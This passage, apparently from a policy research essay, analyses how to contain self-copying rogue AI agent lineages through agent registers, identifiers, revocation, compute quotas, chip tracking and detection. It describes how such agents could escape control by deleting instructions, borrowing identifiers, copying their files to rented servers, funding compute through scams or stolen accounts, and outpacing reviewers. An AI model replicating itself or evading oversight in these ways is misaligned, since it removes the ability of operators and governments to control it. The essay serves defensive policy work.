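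Suppose 2% of instances in each generation pick up a bad habit while working, and the habit has no effect on how many successors they leave. After fifty generations, about 64% of the population has the habit if successors inherit it, compared with 2% if every instance starts from a clean template. Clean templates also prevent a habit from spreading by leading instances to request more sub-agents, because the new instances start without it.

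In the DGM, by contrast, the agent that takes the tests also writes its successor's code. The DGM improves this way, so a strict separation would give up that benefit. A compromise is to let working instances suggest changes, which people test before updating the template. Reviewing one template a week is much more feasible than reviewing thousands of memory files. However, selection could then favour suggestions that impress reviewers. A mistake in the template would also reach every new instance at once, so the operator should introduce changes gradually and keep the old template.

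Cancer shows how this separation can fail. Tumour cells escape the body's limits on division, and their descendants vary and compete. The lineage usually dies with its host, although a few cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils spread from animal to animal. A working agent that could read its own files and rent a machine might start a lineage in a similar way. The separation is stronger if working instances call the model over a network and never hold its weights.

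### What restrictions on open weights can achieve

That protection disappears if the same weights are available to download. A signature stops altered weights only on machines that check for it, and anyone who has the weights can run them elsewhere. Withdrawing a published model doesn't delete existing copies. A licence can forbid removing safety training or letting agents copy themselves, but it won't stop most people who intend to do either.

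Restricting future releases of model weights can limit the abilities that a rogue lineage inherits. In the Palisade experiment, for example, Opus 4.6 could pass on only Qwen, a weaker open model. If developers withhold the weights of their strongest models and nobody steals them, a lineage can inherit at most the abilities of the best published model. This delays more capable rogue lineages, but the limit rises each time a more capable model is published.

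Such restrictions cannot undo what is already possible with published models. Some of the open models that Pan and colleagues tested could already copy themselves. A lineage could also improve through changes to its code while its weights stayed fixed, as the DGM did. Safety training before publication helps only as long as its effects last, and every open model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. Developers could test for this before release, but they couldn't anticipate every change that users might make.

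Broad restrictions would also hinder outside research. Shao and colleagues needed open weights to study self-training, and So and colleagues ran Qwen models on their own machines. The case for withholding weights is therefore strongest when a model is clearly better than any published one at copying itself and staying running. If an equally capable model is already available, withholding another does little to limit what a rogue lineage can inherit.

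## Registering and identifying agents

Shared copy budgets, comparisons with a founder and clean templates all require knowing which instance started which. A company can keep those records for agents on its own platform. But agents also deal with outside services, which need to recognise an agent and find out who is responsible for it. A *register* holds the records, and an *identifier* is the name or number that links a running instance to its entry in the register.

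### What a register has to record

A register needs six things about each instance to be of use against selection:

- an identifier that no other instance has ever had
- its parent, or a note that a person started it as a founder
- its operator, the person or company that answers for it
- its permissions, including how many successors it may start
- any changes to its weights, code, instructions or memory since copying
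- when and why it ended

Suppose the register shows this family, all under one operator and with the same permissions:

| Instance | Parent | New change | Successors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | B, C | ended |
| B | A | none | D | ended |
| C | A | deleted "ask before starting a helper" | E, F, G | ended |
| D | B | none | H | ended |
| E | C | none | I, J | ended |
| F | C | none | K, L | ended |
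| G | C | none | M, N | ended |
| H | D | none | none yet | running |
| I to N | E, F or G | none | none yet | running |

The parent links show that six of the seven running agents descend from C. A simple count would miss this and might not worry anyone. B and D left one successor each, so their R is 1, while C, E, F and G left nine in total, so theirs is 2.25. The record of changes suggests that the deleted line caused the growth, but the operator would still have to test this.

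The end dates matter because they show which instances are still running. Someone who counted the running instances as finished would divide 13 successors by 14 instances, get 0.93 and wrongly conclude that the family was dying out. The same mistake gives a figure below 1 for any family with a single founder, however fast it grows, because every instance except the founder is a successor of another.

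Fast growth can also be luck. If instances leave one successor each on average, purely at random, about 21 in every 1,000 groups of four will leave nine or more in total and raise a false alarm. If instances I to N also left two successors each, the branch would have 21 successors from ten ended instances. Chance alone would produce that many in fewer than two in every 1,000 groups of ten, but waiting for this evidence would let the branch grow from six running instances to twelve.

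Gaps in the register make growth look slower. If the register misses a fifth of all successors, a true R of 1.2 appears as 0.96. Merged agents can make growth look faster. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes combining approved components from two or more parents and giving each resulting agent a new identity and new keys. Zhu and Wang's ledger allows only one parent per agent. A register that allows two must credit each parent with half a successor to avoid counting merged agents twice.

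### Identifiers for single instances

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for every instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session with one user. One part of the ID names the system and the other names the instance. The deployer, the company that runs the agent, attaches a description of the system, a list of past incidents and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. If a user splits a conversation into two branches, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the original.

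Chan and colleagues illustrate the links with scam phone calls. A user tells an agent to make the calls, and it creates sub-agents, perhaps at several AI companies. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. They concede that the police could probably find the user through internet addresses anyway, so in this case IDs might only save time.

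A user can also avoid the link between an old session and a new one by pasting the old session's text into the new one. The new instance then inherits everything in the text but appears to have no parent. This leaves a serious gap in a record of selection, though it hardly affects a police inquiry that has other evidence.

Chan and co-authors developed the idea in two other papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes an "agent card" with test results and past incidents, and identifiers that connect an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs with the process numbers in an operating system, which let an administrator restrict one misbehaving program without affecting the rest.

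An identifier has to belong to the running instance rather than to its files. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) treats the program file as the identity, ties it to an operator through a biometric check and uses cryptographic proofs to show which code ran. This would expose a swapped program, but a code-based identity alone cannot distinguish two identical copies. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the file fingerprint separate from the instance's identity. A restored old version gets a new identifier even if every byte is the same.

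### Identifiers tied to a person or company

Other designs start by identifying who is accountable for an agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of "A-corps", legal entities through which AI agents would do business. The registry stores each A-corp's owners and public keys. An agent signs its credential with a secret key, and the other party checks the signature against the registry in milliseconds, much as browsers already check websites. The agent can also issue limited tokens to its sub-agents.

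*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal for a tiered register modelled on company law. Operators who register get some protection from liability, and in return they post a bond and accept a procedure for disputes. Of these designs, this one gives operators the clearest reason to register voluntarily.

Website owners mostly encounter a simpler system called Web Bot Auth. A bot's operator publishes a public key and signs the bot's requests with the matching secret key. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, recognises signed agents and keeps a list of verified bots. A signature can show which company's agent sent a request, but if all the agent's instances sign with the same key, the signature doesn't show which instance sent the request or what that instance's parent was.

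*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, recommends building on existing systems for identifying agents inside companies. These include SPIFFE, which gives each program its own credential, and OAuth 2.0, which lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password.

Open directories are at the other extreme. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a set of registers on public blockchains where an agent gets a number and publishes its abilities and addresses. The identifier is a token that its owner can transfer, so an agent with a good record can pass to a new owner. The design includes a third register for independent checks of agents' work, but the researchers found no live version on the blockchains they studied. A listing therefore helps people find an agent without proving much about it.

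| Design | Who issues the identifier | Who checks it | How someone withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance IDs | The deployer | Services, users and other agents | Services block the ID, and the deployer can stop the instance |
| A-corp registry | The registry for the company, and its agents for sub-agents | The other party to a transaction | The registry would remove the company's key |
| Web Bot Auth | The operator, who publishes a key | The website or its security provider | The operator withdraws the key, or the keeper of a list deletes the entry |
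| Company credentials | The employer's identity system | The company's own services | The employer disables the credential or lets it expire |
| ERC-8004 | A program on the blockchain | Anyone who reads the register | Clients can only leave bad feedback |

### Revoking an identifier

Revoking one instance's identifier doesn't affect successors that have their own identifiers. Zhu and Wang propose a *lineage cut*. In the family above, a cut at C would cancel the permissions of all nine of its descendants. It would take effect when each descendant next tried a protected action, even if that descendant was offline at the time of the cut. A descendant could continue only with fresh permission from a source outside the lineage. B's side of the family would be unaffected.

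Revoking an agent's registration works only where services check the current register before they act. Many services instead accept a credential until it expires. If credentials last a day and agents copy themselves every ten minutes, a revoked agent's lineage could produce 144 generations before the credential expires. Ten-minute credentials would reduce that to one, but 10,000 agents would then need 1.44 million renewals a day, and an outage in the renewal service would stop all of them.

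Revocation also has to reach every service that accepts the credential. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) covers this problem in gateways that connect agents to tools, and cites a proposed standard for global token revocation that was still a draft in February 2026. Chan and colleagues note that cancelling an agent's access token at one service doesn't stop the agent from signing up at another. With a shared identifier, the second service could learn of the first one's decision if someone reported it.

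### Standards and laws in late 2026

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes it as industry-led and aimed at voluntary guidelines. A 2026 concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists open questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November the official project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), still listed the project as soliciting comments. The centre had published a summary of the responses but had not yet drafted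 a project description.

Industry protocols are further along but also unfinished. The drafts cited in *terms.txt* (2026) show that the internet's main standards body was still working on Web Bot Auth in September. The company Proof has launched x401, which lets a service request proof of who authorised an agent, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey from April, found no technical standard that covered delegation from beginning to end.

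China may be the first country to make identity codes for AI agents compulsory. Its GB/Z 185-2026 standards include parts on identity codes, identity management and how agents find one another. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* reports that the standards authority plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after a pilot. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* summarises a policy in which a separate registration platform for agents was only "under exploration".

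Estonia has chosen a voluntary scheme. The prime minister said that an agent might, for example, have permission only to view data or to make payments up to a fixed limit (Government of Estonia, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*). The cabinet approved a bill on 12 November (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). According to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026), the bill would amend the Public Information Act. It still needs parliament's approval.

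Under Estonia's plan, people could register a code that distinguishes their agent's actions from their own, and a central database would show whom the agent acts for. Only private individuals can take part at first, with one agent each, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, objected that registration achieves nothing unless agents can also prove their identity as securely as people can with an ID card. The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, replied that technical work was under way in parallel and that the scheme imposes no obligations. Cybernetica's engineering point seems right to me, since anyone could copy a code that has no secret key behind it.

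 For controlling selection the bill has a further limit: a single code per person would not record which instance started which.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act for comment in June. It would create a register of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* explains that platforms with more than 50 million US users would have to give access to registered agents that a user has authorised, and the user could revoke that authorisation. The access requirement would reward registration, as Werbach's scheme does. New York has opened a portal under its RAISE Act to register large AI developers rather than agents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

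The European Union's AI Act provides for a register of high-risk systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the register records each system and its provider but doesn't connect the entry to what the system does when running, and that it probably leaves out most agents. The Act also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues point out that they may still not know which one. None of these laws and drafts would require an operator to record every instance and its parent.

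### How identifiers fail

Anyone who obtains an ordinary access key can use it, and NIST warns that people often leave such keys in unprotected files or give an agent their own password. When an agent logs in with a user's password, the service's log shows only the user. Newer methods tie a token to a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. These methods offer less protection against an agent that controls the machine where the key is stored. *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that even a genuine signature doesn't prove an agent is involved, because an ordinary script can use the same identity.

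Borrowed identifiers also make the family tree inaccurate. If C's six running descendants all used H's identifier, the register would show them as a single instance from the slow-growing lineage. A service might detect the same identifier in six places at once, but only if it compared its records with other services' records. Chan and colleagues warn that misuse could lead to accusations against innocent users, and advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

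An operator with many identities can get around copying limits without forging anything. Under a cap of 20 copies per lineage, someone who registers 50 founding agents can have 1,000 copies. Counting copies across all of an accountable person's lineages closes this gap, unless that person sets up several companies. Requiring a bond for each founding agent makes registering many of them expensive, including for honest experimenters.

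Agents that people run on their own computers are hard to list centrally. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing identifiers automatically, much as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites. Free, automatic identifiers would make registration easy for hobbyists, but also for an operator with 50 false founders. A sensible compromise would be to give free identifiers few permissions and require an identity check or bond from anyone who wants permission to start many successors.

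A register can threaten privacy even if it contains no names. Timestamps and incident reports can reveal who a user is, and services can track a person by comparing long-lived identifiers, much as they do with cookies. Governments could also force deployers to reveal users. Much of this risk is avoidable, because calculating R requires parent links and end dates but no names. The deployer could store the names separately and release them only under a legal order. Operators would still need some way to add up one person's lineages, so the separation can't be complete.

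Registration can also put compliant agents at a disadvantage. Suppose fees and delays reduce the number of successors registered agents leave by 5%, and refusals by services reduce the number unregistered agents leave by 2%. Unregistered agents then leave about 3% more successors (0.98 / 0.95), and selection favours avoiding the register. To reverse this, unregistered agents have to lose a larger share of their successors to refusals than registered agents lose to fees and delays.

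### How many services refuse unidentified agents

Nobody seems to have counted these services, but Cloudflare's share of traffic allows a rough estimate. Cloudflare handles over 16% of global internet traffic and began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). If every site behind Cloudflare refused agents without an identifier, the refusals would apply to sites carrying about 16% of traffic.

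The true share must be far lower. The default applies to crawlers, programs that collect web pages for AI companies, and the motive is mainly commercial. In mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler fetched about 73,000 pages for each visitor sent back to the sites, while Google's fetched 14. Crawlers that identify themselves are the easiest to block, so identification can reduce their access. Many browsing agents look like an ordinary Chrome browser, and *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that voluntary signing doesn't help with agents that choose not to identify themselves.

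*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Six explicitly used Chrome-like browser descriptions and home or local internet addresses, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. A service that required signatures would have turned away 29 of the 30, and few businesses would have accepted that loss of custom, though more agents may sign their requests now. A reasonable guess is that under 5% of services open to the public refuse agents for lack of an identifier, and perhaps under 1%.

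Even a high rate of refusal may not constrain an agent that can try many providers. If 90% of email providers refused unidentified agents, an agent that tried 20 at random would have an 88% chance of finding one that accepted it. If 99% refused, the chance would still be 18%. Identification requirements are much more effective for services with few substitutes.

Chan and colleagues recommend starting with large payments and services for contacting people, and limiting how fast agents without IDs can use them. They want services to keep admitting such agents, which is reasonable while most honest agents have no ID. A strict enough rate limit can still reduce how many successors an unidentified agent can pay for. The same reasoning applies to whatever an agent needs to run, so identity checks on cloud providers' customers could matter more than checks by ordinary websites.

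## Controlling access to computing power

An agent stops when its model stops running. Large models run on accelerators, specialised processors (mostly Nvidia graphics chips) that a few owners rent out to many users. Whoever allocates these processors can limit the number of agent instances, including unregistered ones.

### How many agents a server can run

All the instances on a server can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own memory for the text it is working on. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the open models that Zhao and colleagues tested, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. If other software uses 57 gigabytes, 400 remain for the instances' text after the weights are loaded. The model needs roughly 70 kilobytes for each token, a piece of text somewhat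 shorter than a word.

| Text each instance keeps in view | Memory per instance | Instances on one server | Instances on 750 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.7 GB | 570 | 53,000 |
| 50,000 tokens | 3.5 GB | 114 | 10,600 |
| 100,000 tokens | 7 GB | 57 | 5,300 |

Processing also limits the agents. When 57 instances are working, the server has to read most of the weights from memory for each round of new tokens. That takes at least 15 milliseconds, so no instance can write more than about 65 tokens a second. Instances that are waiting for a website or a program to respond need no processing, and the server can move their memory to ordinary storage, so more agents can exist than the table shows.

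The first instance on a server is by far the most expensive. If each of the server's eight accelerators costs $3 an hour to rent, a lone agent has to cover $24 an hour to keep running. When 57 agents share the server, each has to cover only 42 cents an hour. A rogue lineage that runs its own copy of the model weights is therefore easiest to stop before it has filled its first server.

### Agents that copy only their files

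Some agents can copy themselves without any accelerators. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, describes the risk from agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a computer's files and commands. About 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and the model stays with the company that hosts it. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes OpenClaw agents that a research group's members can start on rented machines with a single command.

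An OpenClaw agent can copy itself by using its owner's login to rent a small server, downloading OpenClaw, copying its own files across and starting the program. Some hosting companies offer a small server free. Even a megabyte of files takes only about a second to upload on a slow home connection, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, would take more than nine days.

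The copy needs an account with a model provider. The provider receives all the text that the agent sends to the model and can cut the agent off. When the essay appeared, only the most advanced models could keep an agent working for long, so a few companies had this control. The author compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses. He or she considers escaped weights a more serious threat, but expects file-copying agents to come sooner because they need less skill.

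This dependence on a provider will weaken as open models improve. In the discussion below *Personality Self-Replicators*, its author accepts that the agents it describes will gradually become agents that run their own models. Until then, agents that run their own models need to be controlled through access to accelerators, and agents that rely on a provider through access to accounts.

### METR's 2024 analysis

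In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined how rogue agents could acquire computing power. METR thought that if the agents could compete with criminals at business email scams, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment, they could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could spend the money on accelerators, either through shell companies or by buying gaming cards. METR estimated that gaming cards made up about a tenth of the computing power then used to run models. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents.

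At the prices above, $100 million a year would rent about 475 servers, enough to run 27,000 instances with 100,000 tokens in context each. The agents would have to rent about 3,800 accelerators without anyone finding out who they were. METR's conclusion is therefore about what capable criminals could do under today's weak checks, and better checks would change it.

Later work has made the technical part more plausible, since agents have now copied themselves between machines in tests. File-copying agents also need far less money to get started than METR's agents did. The weakest assumption is still that agents can earn an income. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions experiments in which agents try to support themselves through prediction markets, odd jobs or new cryptocurrency tokens. Many fail and some succeed, but the author finds it hard to tell the successes from hype.

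*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a scenario in which rogue AIs emerge in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November. On the figures used here, that population would need around 14,000 accelerators and $370 million a year, which is within METR's range. November has passed, and no public report describes anything close to this. That counts against the scenario's timing, though a population that visibly harmed no one would be hard to notice.

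### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US government proposed general identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), the companies would also have to determine whether foreigners were using their data centres to train AI models. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* also included provisions for foreign resellers. It was still a proposal in March 2025.

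The department took a narrower approach in November 2026, with a rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round restrictions on chips by using them remotely in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already provide these companies with that much computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence.

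The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, or 15,832 units. The limit is therefore about 758 H200s, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

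The rule makes suppliers responsible for finding out who uses the chips. They must keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before going ahead, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

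These checks are designed to find Chinese customers, though they could also expose a rogue agent by accident, since a shell company may struggle to document its owners. An agent that posed as a small Brazilian business would be outside the rule's target group no matter how many chips it rented. Even for companies inside that group, 750 accelerators would run the 5,300 instances in the table, or ten times as many if each held less text in memory, so the limit makes more sense as a control on training a large model than on running agents.

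The same rule removed an export category for AI model weights that dated from January 2025 and that the government had never enforced.

Congress may give controls on remote access a firmer legal basis. Before November, BIS did not treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In January, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) had announced a Senate version a month earlier. IAPS, a think tank, supports the idea in its briefing *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* but considers the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The bill was still pending in early December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

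The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues against broad identity checks for AI customers, warning of harm to speech, innovation and privacy. It recommends trying heavier penalties and better-funded enforcement first. It also objects that regulators could not reliably separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work. This is a good objection to checks based on what a customer does, but it has less force against checks based on how many accelerators someone rents, because a cloud company can count those without looking at what they are used for. The heavier penalties would also do little to deter an agent with no owner.

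### Quotas, payments and suspension

A cloud company can limit how many accelerators each account may use and raise the limit once it knows the customer. With a quota of eight accelerators, a rogue lineage that carries DeepSeek-V3.2 could run at most 57 instances with long texts, however much money it had. For file-copying agents, the equivalent is a quota on tokens. If each instance processes a million tokens a day, an account with a daily limit of ten million can support ten instances.

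Both kinds of quota are set mostly by contract. The November rule requires a licence above a set level for certain customers, but ordinary American customers have no legal quota. Checks on outside customers would not cover an AI company's own agents, but the company can apply quotas to those agents through the software that assigns work to processors.

Per-account quotas do little to limit an agent that can open many accounts. Most accounts require a means of payment, and ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet* points out that financial identity checks rely on a document and a face, which an agent lacks. In practice, the agent pays with the authority of a person or company. The seller can see that the payment cleared, but not whether the owner approved it or has since changed their mind.

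American law helps only a little in controlling how agents pay for computing power. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, but an agent can't hand over cash. A cloud company could still require a verified owner before selling more than a small amount of computing power. Cryptocurrency is harder to control. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that agents could move to new tokens faster than anyone could shut the old ones down, and recommends that financial firms plan when to demand stricter identity checks.

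Suspending an account has the most immediate effect on a file-copying agent, because every copy using the account loses its model at once. Providers do this under their own terms of service. The November rule concerns chips and doesn't oblige them to look for rogue agents. Anthropic changed its privacy policy in July 2026 to let it ask some users for a passport or driving licence and a selfie. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the company said this would apply to a small number of flagged accounts, whose owners could appeal. An agent would have difficulty appealing without a human's help.

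Suspension works less well against an agent that has accounts with several providers. If each of five providers independently has a 90% chance of suspending the agent before it copies itself, the agent has a 41% chance of keeping at least one account. That chance would fall sharply if the providers warned one another after the first suspension, but such warnings again depend on a shared identifier.

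### Tracking chips

Cloud companies can check customers only on machines they know about. Location checks could help governments find other machines. In the simplest method, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

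The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists this method alongside site audits and certificates from American companies that all their chips are accounted for. A June amendment from Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) would begin with a government assessment of possible methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines a March version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require such a mechanism on exported chips. Rehman disclaims any legal experience but makes the sound practical objection that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, and owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the chips.

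The act was not yet law in early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with provisions on remote access. That bill has passed every year for half a century. Nvidia announced the same week that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track the location of its processors. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their accelerator imports and power use.

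*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 assessment by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats location checks as a tool against smuggling. The checks are of limited use against rogue agents because they can reveal that a chip is in the wrong country, but not that a legally installed chip in Virginia is running a rogue instance.

### What a quota selects for

A quota on computing power limits the number of agents, but its effect on selection depends on how agents obtain their share. Suppose a pool of servers has room for 1,000 instances, and ten of them carry a trait that makes them better at acquiring computing power, perhaps by outbidding others or persuading users to pay for more. If agents compete for space and carriers leave 1.5 times as many successors as the rest, carriers grow from 1% of the population to 37% in ten generations and 82% in fifteen. As under a population cap, the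 mix of agents changes while the total stays at 1,000.

Competition favors any trait that brings in resources, which could simply be better work but need not be. Ulrich's scenarios include software populations that build up their own computing budgets without anyone planning it.

If each instance instead gets enough computing power for itself and one replacement, skill at acquiring more gives no advantage, and the carriers stay at 1%. This works only if agents cannot sell or save their allotments, since a market would bring the competition back. As with copy caps, the operator should tie each allotment to an accountable person or company rather than an account.

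Allotments can also favour agents that need less memory. If each customer gets seven gigabytes, a variant that keeps 50,000 tokens in context can run two instances, while one that keeps 100,000 can run only one. The smaller variant gains a larger share of the instances without using a larger share of the computing power. The operator may welcome the saving, but less so if the text is shorter because it omits a safety instruction. Counting instances as well as gigabytes towards each customer's limit removes this advantage.

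### Gaps

Identity checks don't stop someone from using a stolen account, because the real owner has already passed them. A quota limits the loss. A stolen server of eight accelerators adds $576 a day to the owner's bill, which most people would notice. But a file-copying agent that adds a few dollars' worth of tokens to a large company's account could go unnoticed for months.

A large training run needs thousands of closely connected accelerators, but agents can run on servers that are not connected to one another. The November rule adds up computing power only within a data centre or across linked ones. Under that wording, a Chinese company could rent 700 accelerators in each of ten unconnected data centres, enough for about 50,000 instances working with long texts, without reaching the limit in any of them.

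Some governments may not cooperate. The American rule applies abroad to covered American chips, even inside foreign-made equipment, and the Commerce Department has said it could use import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. This gives the department considerable influence while American chips dominate, but much less over data centres that don't use them.

Consumer hardware is the largest gap, and smaller models are widening it. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes when stored at half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, and fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. One of the models that copied itself in Palisade's tests was this size. Shops don't check what buyers of gaming cards intend to run, and an agent that breaks into somebody's computer doesn't need to buy hardware. Limits on large accelerators would still keep a lineage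 of agents on consumer hardware from running the strongest models, but stopping it altogether requires finding the machines it is running on.

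## Finding and shutting down rogue instances

A rogue instance running on somebody's gaming computer isn't in any register and doesn't use any cloud quota. Finding it usually takes several organisations, because the company that made the model, the owner of the machine and the network operator each see only part of what the agent does.

### The procedure

| Step | What has to happen | Who can do it |
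|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone spots activity that no permitted agent should produce | The host of the machine, the model's developer, or the victim of an attack |
| Attribute | Investigators find out which model, lineage and operator the instance belongs to | The developer and the host from their own records, and police across companies |
| Contain | The instance loses the ability to copy itself or reach other machines | The host suspends the server, the network operator blocks its traffic, or the developer cuts off the model |
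| Remove | Someone stops the instance, deletes its files and cancels its credentials | The host or the machine's owner, or a state with legal authority |
| Confirm | Investigators search for other copies and for anything the agent left behind | Everyone whose systems it touched |
| Close the source | Someone fixes whatever let the instance out | Usually the developer or operator |

The order of these steps is flexible. A host can suspend a suspicious server without knowing whose agent is on it, and usually should, since an investigation can easily take longer than the agent needs to copy itself. Attribution matters more for the last two steps, because searching for an agent's relatives is hard without knowing where it came from.

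Detection relies on activity that permitted agents rarely produce. A host might notice an unregistered agent, an unexplained rise in an account's spending, or a login used from two places at once. A developer that supplies the model can also check what the agent writes. Most of these signs have innocent explanations.

States have legal powers that companies lack, but they start with the least information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played the US president's security advisers during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, and learned a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. They also noted that the government would depend on network owners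 for information and had no plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. A role-play can't predict what a real government would do, but the missing plan is a practical problem.

### How fast removal has to be

Suppose a rogue instance copies itself every 10 hours on average for as long as it runs. R, the average number of copies it makes, is then its average survival time divided by 10 hours. If responders stop instances after 6 hours on average, R is 0.6, and one escape leads to an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 instances, including the one that escaped. If instances survive for 12 hours on average, R is 1.2 and the lineage can grow.

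| Average survival | R | Average number of instances per escape |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 6 hours | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 9 hours | 0.9 | 10 |
| 12 hours | 1.2 | no limit |

Faster removal helps most near the threshold. Cutting average survival from 9 hours to 6 prevents 7.5 instances per escape, while cutting it from 6 to 3 prevents about one more.

A lineage above the threshold can still die out by chance, but after several escapes, it is unlikely that every lineage will. If copying and removal happen randomly at steady rates, the chance that ten separate lineages with an R of 1.2 all die out is about 16%.

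Starting late makes removal take longer. If nobody removes any instances for the first two days, one instance becomes about 120 on average. If responders then cut average survival to 6 hours, they need another three days to get the expected number below one.

*Evolutionary AI Control* cites models of computer viruses in which containment also depends on how quickly responders act relative to the rate of new infection. The ten-hour figure is only an example. An agent that copies just its own text files might need a few minutes, so removal would also have to take minutes, which is too fast to ask a person about each case. Responders have more time when an agent has to move hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Even when R stays below 1, new escapes can keep a rogue population going.

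### False alarms

Rogue instances are presumably rare, so even a good detector can flag far more legitimate agents than rogue ones. Suppose a cloud company hosts a million agents, of which 100 are rogue, and its detector flags 95% of the rogue agents and 1% of the legitimate ones. It will flag 95 rogue agents and 9,999 legitimate ones. If the company shut down every flagged agent, it would stop about 105 legitimate agents for every rogue one.

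Checking flagged agents by hand takes time, during which the rogue instances can copy themselves. If each check takes 15 minutes, 100 reviewers need about 25 hours to check them all, and a flagged rogue instance waits 12.6 hours on average. At one copy every 10 hours, R, the average number of copies each instance makes before it is shut down, is about 1.3, so the lineage can grow even though the detector flagged nearly all of it immediately. Suspending every flagged agent until it is reviewed would solve this, but it would also stop nearly 10,000 customers' agents for half a day on average.

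A second automatic test would shorten the list. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, about 90 rogue instances and 100 legitimate ones remain, and the reviewers can finish in half an hour. In practice the mistakes will probably overlap, since both tests may flag a legitimate agent that looks odd.

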